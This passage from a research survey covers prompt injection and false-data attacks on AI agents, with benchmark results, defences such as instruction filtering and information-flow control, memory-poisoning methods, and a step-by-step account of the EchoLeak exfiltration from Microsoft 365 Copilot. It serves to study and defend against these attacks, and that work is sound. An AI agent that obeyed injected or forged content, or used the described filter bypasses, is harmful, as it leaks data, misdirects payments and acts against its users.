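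Success rates also depended on where the attacker placed the instructions. Against GPT-5.4, instructions in the agent's surroundings, such as emails, messages and reviews, succeeded in 22.2% of cases, compared with 41.7% for those in tool descriptions and 83.3% for those in skill files. For Claude Code the figures were 19.7%, 31.4% and 27.8%. Agents seem to treat tool descriptions and skill files as part of their own setup, and tampering with a skill file comes close to decision rule poisoning. Because rates differ by route, the overall rates in the table depend on the benchmark's mix of these attacks, and an attacker who can only send an email should expect a lower rate.

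The direct attacks also include more than prompt injection. In many of them, a malicious user wants the agent to help harm someone else, so the direct-attack column partly measures the agent's willingness to assist with misuse.

### A market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested an even more limited attacker in a simulated market, where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A dishonest business could change only its own description. In one version, the description contained a fake system instruction to always choose that business. A stronger version imitated an emergency alert, claimed that competitors were under investigation or had closed because of contamination, and told shopping agents not to contact them.

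The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any manipulation. GPT-4.1 also resisted well. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted in most conditions, but the stronger injection raised the dishonest restaurant's average to 1.6 payments. Injections often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small model Qwen3-4B.

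The stronger injection combines an instruction with false claims about competitors, so its success does not show which persuaded the model. Bansal and colleagues also tested false awards and invented reviews that contained no instruction, which are listed in the table as input data poisoning. One apparently resistant model, Qwen3-14B, gave little money to dishonest businesses mainly because it often failed to pay anyone.

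### Results from system cards

AI developers publish their own tests in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives some of the lowest attack success rates so far. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is strong evidence that the success rate is low, but does not establish that it is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

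OpenAI updated its card for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the model Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rates for its sister models Terra and Luna were 3.32% and 2.94%. In most of the DTap results, by contrast, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones. The two tests define direct attacks differently. OpenAI counts a user's attempts to override higher-priority instructions, whereas DTap includes users who ask for help with harm.

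Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not hold for their current agents.

An earlier Gray Swan test included Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% against the Google and OpenAI models. These models date from 2025, and the tests used different attacks, so the gap between 92% and 2% does not reliably measure progress.

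### What the attackers needed to know

The experiments support the table's classification of prompt injection as a black-box attack. The dishonest restaurants needed only the ability to publish a description. DTap's attacks transferred unchanged from GPT-5.1 to models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so an attacker could develop them on a surrogate model. The attacks through tool descriptions and skill files required more access, because the victim had to install something, but no knowledge of the model.

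Knowing more about an agent or its defences can help an attacker. AgentDojo's Tool Knowledge attack, which Costa and colleagues chose as the most powerful version of its standard attack, assumes that the attacker knows which tools the agent has. In a test of their own defence, Das and colleagues gave expert attackers the source code and showed them which words the defence had removed from each malicious email. With that feedback, some attackers found that they could get instructions past the defence by putting punctuation inside key words. None of these studies varied the attacker's knowledge while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how much that knowledge helps.

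### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Benchmark results are usually an average success rate over a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can discard the failures and needs only one success. Suppose ten versions of an injection each work in 5% of scenarios, and no two work in the same ones. The benchmark average is 5%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds in half the scenarios.

The attacker's skill also matters. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections and compared it with human testers on the same set of indirect injection scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. A developer who had tested only with people would have greatly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

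Repeated attempts also raised the success rate in the Gray Swan test. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others, and more attempts do little against a scenario that is nearly immune. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th.

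Tests of defences are also weak when the attacker does not adapt to the defence. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* proposes a second model, or judge, that compares each tool call with the user's task. Five judges blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls that came from injections or poisoned knowledge bases, but the attacker in this test knew nothing about the judge and never adapted to it. The judges also block legitimate calls. If 1% of calls were malicious, only 22.7% of those blocked by the best locally run judge would be real attacks.

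DTap is biased in the other direction because its attacks had already succeeded against one agent. Its attack success rates are therefore higher than a random collection of injections would produce, but probably lower than an attacker could achieve by practising on the target itself.

### Removing instructions from tool outputs

Das and colleagues start from the principle that data should not contain commands. Their defence, CommandSans, deletes any instruction to an AI system from a tool's output, whether or not it seems malicious, and lets the agent continue with the rest.

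To build the filter, the researchers took 4,000 samples from two public datasets of tool use and instruction following. GPT-4 marked the passages that give instructions to an AI system and left instructions to people unmarked. The researchers then trained a small model with 279 million parameters to label each token as part of such an instruction or not. They chose a model that cannot follow instructions itself, since an attacker could otherwise inject instructions into the filter. When the agent calls a tool, the filter labels the output, deletes the marked tokens and passes on the rest. A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing malicious prompts, and on text with random characters inserted.

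The second version greatly reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CommandSans* | Ordinary tasks, undefended | Ordinary tasks, CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

The filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed only slightly, by four or five percentage points for two of the models and not at all for GPT-4o. It also worked fairly well against the expert attackers, who could place one email in an agent's inbox. Their attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without the filter and 2.8% of the time with its first version. Das and colleagues then trained the second version to resist the punctuation trick, which lowered the rate to 1.7%.

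One of the 360 submissions presented the attacker's orders as compliance rules from a third party, and the filter did not recognise them as instructions. Distinguishing instructions to people from instructions to AI systems leaves another gap. In one training example, an email asks a man named John to pay into the sender's bank account. GPT-4 left the request unmarked because it was meant for a person, but an agent that manages John's payments might act on it.

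### Tracking what may influence an action

In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data by its source and uses the labels to decide which actions the data may influence. It does not check whether the data contains instructions. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that works this way.

Each label has two parts. The first records integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything that combines the two is untrusted:

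T ⊔ U = U

The second part lists who may read the data. A text that draws on two sources may go only to people who may read both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

In the simplest design, one email from a stranger makes the whole session untrusted, and the agent can do nothing important afterwards. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions:

1. The user's request enters the session with a trusted label.
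2. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model plans with the names. Asked to forward three emails to a colleague, it can call the messaging tool and pass the variable without reading the emails.
4. If the task requires understanding the text, a second model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in a new variable. The software can restrict this answer to a few options, such as yes or no.
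5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows an action with consequences only if the model chose it in a trusted session, and allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

In the invoice example, the model would not see the passage on the supplier's website unless it opened the variable containing it. The session would then become untrusted, and the code would block the email.

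Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The middle column of results below is for an agent that checks labels but does not hide text in variables.

| | Undefended agent | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
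| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Full protection reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks by between 16 and 46 percentage points. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and switching to o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

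The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every point of attack from the start. An owner in practice would have to predict those points. The design also assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it would not stop the attacks that DTap delivers through them.

### Whether these defences stop false data

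Filtering out instructions does not stop false data that contains no instructions. Das and colleagues found this limit in a test with questions about computer code, where each injection came with malicious code. The filter deleted the instructions but left the code, and the attack success rate barely changed, falling from 35.5% to 35.0% with the first version of the filter and 33.0% with the second.

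Information-flow control can stop some false data because it labels data by its source rather than its content. If the invoice agent's owner labels incoming bills as untrusted, a false statement on a bill never reaches the model that decides whether to pay. The statement can still affect the decision if the owner accepts a yes-or-no answer from the second model, which has read the bill. A forged entry in the supplier directory would reach the deciding model if the owner labels the whole directory as trusted.

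False data can also enter the content of a permitted action. Costa and colleagues' policies let an agent send a message containing text from an untrusted source if the decision to send it is trusted, so the agent can repeat a lie from an email in its summary to a manager. A stricter policy could require every part of an action to come from trusted data, but the invoice agent could then no longer take an amount or account number from a bill. The owner would need a trusted record of both before the agent could pay.

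## Tests of false data fed to working agents

When a fraudster gets a forged entry into the supplier directory, the invoice agent pays the fraudster while obeying its owner, and a filter that looks for commands finds none in the entry. A closer look at the wording may not help either. By Bayes' rule,

odds of falsehood given the wording = prior odds × P(wording | false) / P(wording | true)

A forger who copies the style of genuine entries makes the two probabilities nearly equal, so the ratio is close to 1 and the wording is almost no help in judging whether an entry is true. Wang and Saxena (2026) make a similar argument about news in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. A made-up report of a chief executive's arrest can look just like a real one, so a filter that checks only the text cannot block the fake report without also blocking the real one.

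### False news against injected instructions

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each decision, the agent receives a stock's price and technical indicators, its own current position and some news. It then chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker can only post text where the agent's news feed will pick it up, and knows nothing about the model or its prompt.

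The researchers wrote 25 items of misleading information and 20 injected instructions, and tested each one ten times on each of 15 US stocks. This gave 3,750 runs with misleading information and 3,000 with injected instructions. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. In 150 further runs without an attack, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

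| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False facts, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim that seems to come from several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague optimism or pessimism | 50.7% |
| All misleading information | 61.7% |
| False claims of authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Orders to change its instructions | 16.9% |
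| Orders to bypass its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Orders to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

The agent has no tools, so the last type of instruction could not work as intended. Without that type, the average for injected instructions is 16.2%. One type of misleading information, the one-sided selection, also contains an instruction to decide on the chosen indicators alone. Without it, the average for misleading information is about 64%, so the gap remains large after both corrections.

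Two false facts changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks: the chief executive's arrest, and a finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest report, it never changed the decision, although they tested this on only one stock. Adding 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not reduce the effect of the false facts, but none of those headlines contradicted them.

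### What the agent was already going to do

Success also depended on what the agent would have done without the attack. A fake indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators already favoured buying and the fake ones usually could not outweigh them. False facts changed 69% of hold decisions and 100% of buy decisions.

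In a smaller test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 58% of the time when the agent owned no shares and never when it owned some. Owning shares is probably less protective than this suggests, because the agent would have sold them without the attack, so bad news that also made it sell did not count as a change.

Stronger models resisted some of the attacks. In tests of five attacks on five stocks, GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators and the claim attributed to several supposed sources, but false facts succeeded 93% of the time. Wang and Saxena explain that a model can compare a fake indicator with the real ones in front of it, but nothing in the agent's data contradicts an invented report of an arrest. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its decision after false facts 43% of the time. Across all five attacks, the average success rate was almost the same against GPT-5 (45%) as against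 GPT-4o (44%).

### Why the gap may be smaller for other agents

False news suits the attacker's goal in this experiment. A trading agent's job is to react to information about companies, so a false report leads directly to a trade. An attacker with a goal outside the agent's task, such as getting it to email a client list, would still need an instruction.

The injected instructions were also fairly weak. They came from a fixed list, and the agent made a single decision without tools, so they had little to exploit. Chen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against tool-using agents with newer models, and these succeeded 18% to 56% of the time, compared with 14% here.

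Another problem is that Wang and Saxena labelled the attacks as adversarial. They tested removing the label, but only for false information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but 46% of the same items succeeded when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Across four models from three companies, the unlabelled items succeeded 46% to 72% of the time. The label may also have suppressed the injected instructions, so the true gap between the two kinds of attack could be narrower.

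Some decisions may also have been so close that almost any added text could change them. Injected instructions never worked on four of the stocks, but succeeded more than half the time on two others. The researchers did not add harmless text of similar length for comparison.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trading agent can resist instructions and still be easy to mislead. It does not show that false data is four times as effective against agents in general.

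### Pages that anyone can edit

Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling subscriptions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users post the content. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions on the same topic. An attacker can therefore choose a page the systems are likely to retrieve without guessing how a user will phrase a question.

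The researchers left the real web untouched. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. The attack succeeds if the agent retrieves the page and then mentions the invented name:

P(mention) = P(retrieved) × P(mention | retrieved)

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and in 50.6% of those runs its report named something that did not exist. That is about 31% of all its reports. STORM retrieved the altered page in 76% of runs and OmniThink in 57%.

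These agents normally saw only a short extract from each page, where 13 words stand out. In another test, they received whole Reddit threads, and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they read. The invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports whose searches had returned it. Agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service but were much more reluctant to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

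Zhang and colleagues counted the citations commercial systems gave, because testing those systems would have required planting false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's system is probably less exposed, although an agent can also use pages it does not cite.

One planted line was phrased as a command to "choose" an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. It belongs with false data because it is addressed to diners, and the agent repeats it as a recommendation instead of carrying it out. The filter that Das and colleagues built removes only instructions to AI systems, so it would probably leave this line in place.

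### False advice for security agents

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied agents that test software for exploitable weaknesses and search public write-ups for advice. The researchers planted write-ups that each contained a false claim, for example that a built-in protection made a real weakness impossible to exploit. An agent that believed the claim would give up on the right approach. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce and could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

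Agents generally rejected claims that contradicted the source code they could see. If the code did not settle the matter, their response depended on what the model had learned in training, and a newer version of Claude rejected some claims that an older one had accepted. Agents consistently accepted claims about how software behaves while running, which they could not see in the code.

Tests on 11 real vulnerabilities produced a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous vulnerabilities and a recent one in the database software Redis. It accepted the other seven false claims, which concerned recent vulnerabilities and depended on how the software ran.

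This evidence comes from a small number of cases chosen by the researchers. They also sorted claims into categories partly by whether agents accepted them, so the categories fit these results better than they would fit new cases. In many tests, the researchers either gave the agent the false write-up directly or withheld correct ones. The results best represent an agent working on a new problem with little reliable information about it.

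### Slanted prices and false sensor readings

An attacker may not even need to state anything false. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which two or three firms let language models set their prices. The attacker edited what one firm's agent read, by writing a rival's price in cents instead of dollars, changing the order of the firms, or adding a comment about the market. None of these edits told the agent what to charge. Lee and Park measured the effect with an index of the firms' average profit π̄:

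Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the highest profit the firms could earn together. An index of 0 means the firms earn π_N, and a negative index means they earn less.

A comment that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening reduced the index from −0.15 to −3.84 when the agents used Gemma-2 9B. All four small models that Lee and Park compared were affected, and larger models were not reliably safer. For Qwen-2.5, the shift was 0.72 with the 7-billion-parameter version, 1.39 with the 14-billion and 0.35 with the 72-billion. Neutral sentences in the same place generally did not account for the effect, although one model also reacted to them.

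The comment counts as input data poisoning because demand in the simulation never weakened. A price given in cents is harder to classify. It changes x to x′, and it changed the prices some models set, but it states the same fact, so checking the facts would not catch it.

Attackers can also falsify measurements. In *ConfGuard*, the maintenance agent relies on a separate model that reads a machine's sensors and estimates how many cycles remain before the machine fails. An attacker can shift that estimate by slightly altering the readings, which contain no text for a filter to inspect. The agent then replaces a healthy machine or leaves a failing one in service, and either decision would be reasonable if the estimate were right. Earlier research found that one fixed pattern of small changes could work on many different readings, so the attacker does not have to calculate a new one each time.

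The *ConfGuard* monitor compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with the machine's recent history and alerts a person if the change is physically impossible. Remaining life can never go up or fall by more than one cycle for each cycle of use, and the attacker cannot change these limits. On 10,196 stretches of engine data, the monitor reduced an undetected attacker's reach from 52.9% to 4.6% on healthy engines and from 15.1% to zero on failing engines. It raised a false alarm on 2.7% of the clean data. A simpler rule, which accepted any estimate within a fixed range, still allowed both attacks.

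With a complete agent, the fixed-pattern attack succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 54% when the only protection was a defensive prompt. However, the monitor depends on an accurate history, and an attacker who controlled the sensors from the beginning could probably build an internally consistent false record.

### False memories

Memory lets false data outlast the session in which the agent read it. *AgentPoison* (2024), an early attack of this kind, planted records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and optimised a trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve those records. The attack resembles a backdoor, but it needs no training and leaves θ unchanged. The attacker does need permission to write to the memory and a way to get the trigger into the request.

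Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. An attack on a medical agent works as follows:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B.
2. The agent looks up patient B, and its software saves the question and the agent's reasoning as an example for later use.
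3. The attacker asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The earlier examples lead the agent to the same reasoning, until the saved question looks entirely normal.
4. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the saved examples, imitates them and answers with patient B's data.

Dong and colleagues tested this attack, called MINJA, on three agents:

| Agent and model | Bad records saved | Later attacks that succeeded |
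|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patients swapped, GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medicines swapped, GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General questions, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| General questions, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | 98.2% | 76.8% |

The average applies only to agents with a shared memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. A busy agent may also be safer, because honest records compete with the planted ones. When the researchers increased the number of honest questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% for medicines and shopping.

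*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with planted instructions. The researchers put one malicious instruction in a tool's output, then followed it through five memory systems as an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna did other tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and in 9% to 46% after they tuned the instruction to each system. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the highest rate was 5.3%, and one system's rate fell from about 15% to zero.

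These attacks start as prompt injection, but the memory software can turn a command into a false fact. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that tells an agent to forward invoices to an outside address. The software may save this as the user's preference. From then on, the agent reads a false statement about what the user wants, and a filter that looks for commands in incoming email can no longer catch it.

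Patlan and colleagues studied agents that trade cryptocurrency. Telling the model to distrust text from social media blocked a request for money planted in a reply, but not an attack through the agent's memory, where planted text looks like the agent's own history. The memory was shared between platforms, so a message on Discord could redirect a payment that someone later requested on X.

### Agent data injection

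Some attacks forge the information that tells an agent where its data came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email whose body imitates the start of a second email from a trusted colleague. The email program treats all of this as one message from the attacker, but the model treats it as two and attributes the second to the colleague.

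The researchers used the same idea on real products. On a shopping page, a fake "Read more" button in a customer's review carried the hidden number of the real "Buy now" button, so an agent trying to read more reviews bought the item instead. In a software project, a stranger posted a comment that seemed to come from the project's maintainer, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the command it recommended.

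Choi and colleagues describe the attack by dividing x into trusted data x_T, such as the sender's address, and untrusted data x_U, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text d to x_U. In the notation used here, successful prompt injection makes the model behave as if d belonged to the instructions:

f_θ(s, x_T, x_U + d) ≈ f_θ(s + d, x_T, x_U)

Agent data injection makes the model behave as if d belonged to the trusted data:

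f_θ(s, x_T, x_U + d) ≈ f_θ(s, x_T + d, x_U)

A test on AgentDojo compared forged data with injected instructions as attacks on an agent that used GPT-5.2. Forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks, and injected instructions in 0.2% of 935. An input filter trained to recognise prompt injection caught 326 of the injected instructions and none of the forged data.

This gap is even wider than the one for trading agents, partly because the instructions came with the 2024 benchmark and developers have since trained models to resist similar attacks. Chen and colleagues' newer indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against an agent with the same model. The gap still shows that training a model to resist familiar commands gives it little protection against forged data.

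Choi and colleagues classify agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection. This is reasonable, since both attacks exploit a model's failure to keep the parts of its input separate. In the four-class table, however, it belongs under input data poisoning, because the attacker does not change s. The agent keeps working on the task its user set, but goes wrong because something in x is false.

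The comment from the fake maintainer counts as false data, even though it includes a command that the agent runs. The user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, and the attacker lied about who wrote the comment. If the comment had led the agent to run a command that nobody had asked for, the attack would have been prompt injection.

When agent data injection forges an email's sender, ordinary code can still expose the forgery because the email program has the real sender on record. The program has no such record for checking an ordinary lie, such as a false report of an arrest, so detecting one requires knowledge of the outside world.

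### Checking the source

Source checking therefore works best against forged origins. The attack on shopping pages failed against OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each button a random identifier that an attacker cannot predict. Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to data field names in their AgentDojo test. The attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history, which the agent then included in the total. A strict form of information-flow control stopped every attack but cut the completion rate on ordinary tasks to 36.5%.

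When a genuine source may be lying, a check can only limit who can give the agent false information. A trading agent could act solely on announcements that a company has signed or filed with a regulator. Wang and Saxena point out that a signed claim can still be false, and that genuine early reports are usually unsigned. Zhang and colleagues could block their attack by dropping all user-written pages, but this made the reports worse. Other customers are often the best source for questions about restaurants or cancelling a subscription.

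Lee and Park's most effective defence deleted market comments before the agent saw them. This blocked every comment they tested, and had no downside because demand in their simulation was fixed. In a real market, some comments would contain news, which the agent would miss.

Asking a model to spot bad entries is less reliable. Dong and colleagues tailored a detection prompt to their attack on medical agents, and it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions in the patient test. The same prompt caught none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 53 of the shopping questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

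### Independent verification

A second source helps only if the attacker does not control it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker has corrupted any one source. The chance that two independent sources are both corrupt is 0.1² = 1%, but if both copied the same post, the chance is still 10%. In the experiment, items that only appeared to have several sources succeeded against the trading agent 61.6% of the time.

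Wang and Saxena tested a single agent and several teams of agents on eight stocks. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks. A team in which three analyst models debated the news before a trader acted on it did no better, at 74%, because the debate turned the false story into an apparent consensus. When the analysts worked separately and another model combined their views, only 9% of attacks succeeded. All three analysts had read the same false item, so the improvement came from the cautious summary that reached the trader, not from additional sources. That caution might also make the team ignore real news, which the experiment cannot rule out because only one of the eight stocks led to a trade when there was no attack.

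Verification can work very well when the agent already has better evidence. Park and colleagues told their security agent to separate the claims it could check from those it could not. On five challenges, this reduced its acceptance of false claims from 100% to almost zero, because the agent went back to the source code. Comparing several write-ups also helped, but only when at least one was correct, and a newly discovered vulnerability may not have a correct one yet. An agent with the right tools could sometimes test a claim by running the software, though none of the agents in the study tried to.

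If no check is possible in time, the owner can limit what the agent does with an unconfirmed claim. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, one false piece of good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. A rule that allowed the agent to commit only 5% of its buying power on any unconfirmed report would have limited this to $1,000. The invoice agent could hold the first payment to any new bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number from an old record, not the one on the bill.

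## Attacks observed in deployed agents

Laboratory tests show what an attack can do to an agent, but not whether anyone uses it. Reports from outside the laboratory cover three kinds of event. In a real attack, someone tries to exploit or harm an agent's owner or users. In a vulnerability disclosure, outside researchers show that a product in use has a flaw, usually after telling its maker. In a red-team exercise, a company's own staff attack its products to find weaknesses. Only real attacks are evidence of what criminals do, since the other two show what they could have done.

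The largest public collection used here is *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE now updates it monthly, and the July 2026 release has 68 case studies, 18 labelled "incident" and 50 labelled "exercise". These labels don't quite match the three kinds, because the exercises include both outside researchers' findings and owners' tests, and a security researcher carried out one of the incidents, an intrusion into the code of the face recognition company Clearview AI.

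Most of the incidents have little to do with agents. They include fraudsters who fooled face recognition, thieves who used stolen accounts to run language models, and malware that queried a model for commands. Only three are attempts to make an AI agent, or a similar tool built on a language model, act against its users.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which works as follows:

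1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like instructions to a person and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The email repeats its instructions under headings on many routine workplace subjects, which makes Copilot's search more likely to return part of it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these subjects. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
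4. Copilot follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It would block an unknown site, but the address leads through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service passes the request, and the information in it, to the attacker.

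The employee never has to open the email or click on anything, so Ravia calls the flaw "zero-click". The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite it.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both made the flaw public on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since there were no known victims. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and it was better placed than most companies to check because it ran the service that would have carried the stolen data. EchoLeak is therefore a researchers' finding, and ATLAS lists it as an exercise.

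In the four-class table, EchoLeak is a nearly black-box indirect prompt injection at deployment. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search represented text, so they made the email cover many subjects instead of tuning it to the search. But they had to find out which links the filter missed and which sites the browser trusted.

Microsoft had a separate defence at several of these steps, and the researchers found a way around each one. In Ravia's view, the underlying fault was that a stranger's text could direct how internal data was used. Information-flow control, which Costa and colleagues tested in FIDES, addresses that fault directly by limiting what untrusted text may influence.

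### A case for each class

The table below classifies EchoLeak and seven other cases from ATLAS. All eight are active attacks as Shirey defines them. The entries for class, knowledge and stage follow the definitions in earlier sections, not ATLAS's own categories.

| Case | Kind of observation | Class | Knowledge | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers' finding | Prompt injection | Black box | Deployment | Internal data leaked in tests |
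| Skynet malware, 2025 | Real attack | Prompt injection | Black box | Deployment | Failed on the models tested |
| Copilot bank details, 2024 | Researchers' finding | Prompt injection and input data poisoning | Grey box | Deployment | Copilot gave the attacker's account details |
| ID.me benefit fraud, 2020–21 | Real attack, not on an agent | Input data poisoning | Black box | Deployment | At least $3.4 million paid out |
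| VirusTotal samples, 2020 | Real attack, not on an agent | Training data contamination | Black box | Data gathering | Broken files classified as ransomware |
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | Real attack | Decision rule poisoning, loosely | Grey box | Deployment | Failed because of a coding error |
| OpenClaw settings, 2026 | Researchers' finding | Decision rule poisoning | Grey box | Deployment | Approval step switched off |
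| Postmark email tool, 2025 | Real attack | None of the four | Black box | Deployment | Attacker received users' emails |

**Prompt injection.** The Skynet malware contained text meant to make AI analysis tools report that the file was harmless. Check Point, the security company that found it, could not get the text to work on the models it tried, and the malware itself seemed unfinished. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* describes a more determined attempt from December 2025, in which one website used 24 injection techniques at once against AI systems that screen advertisements. Both attackers were trying to get approval from automated reviewers.

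**Input data poisoning.** ATLAS lists no incident in which someone defeated an AI agent with false data alone. The closest is a fraud against California's unemployment office, which used the company ID.me to verify claimants' identities. One man filed at least 180 false claims using stolen identities and forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. The software correctly matched his selfie to the photograph on the licence, but the licence was false, like the directory entry in the invoice example. ID.me's software only checked identities and was not an agent with tools.

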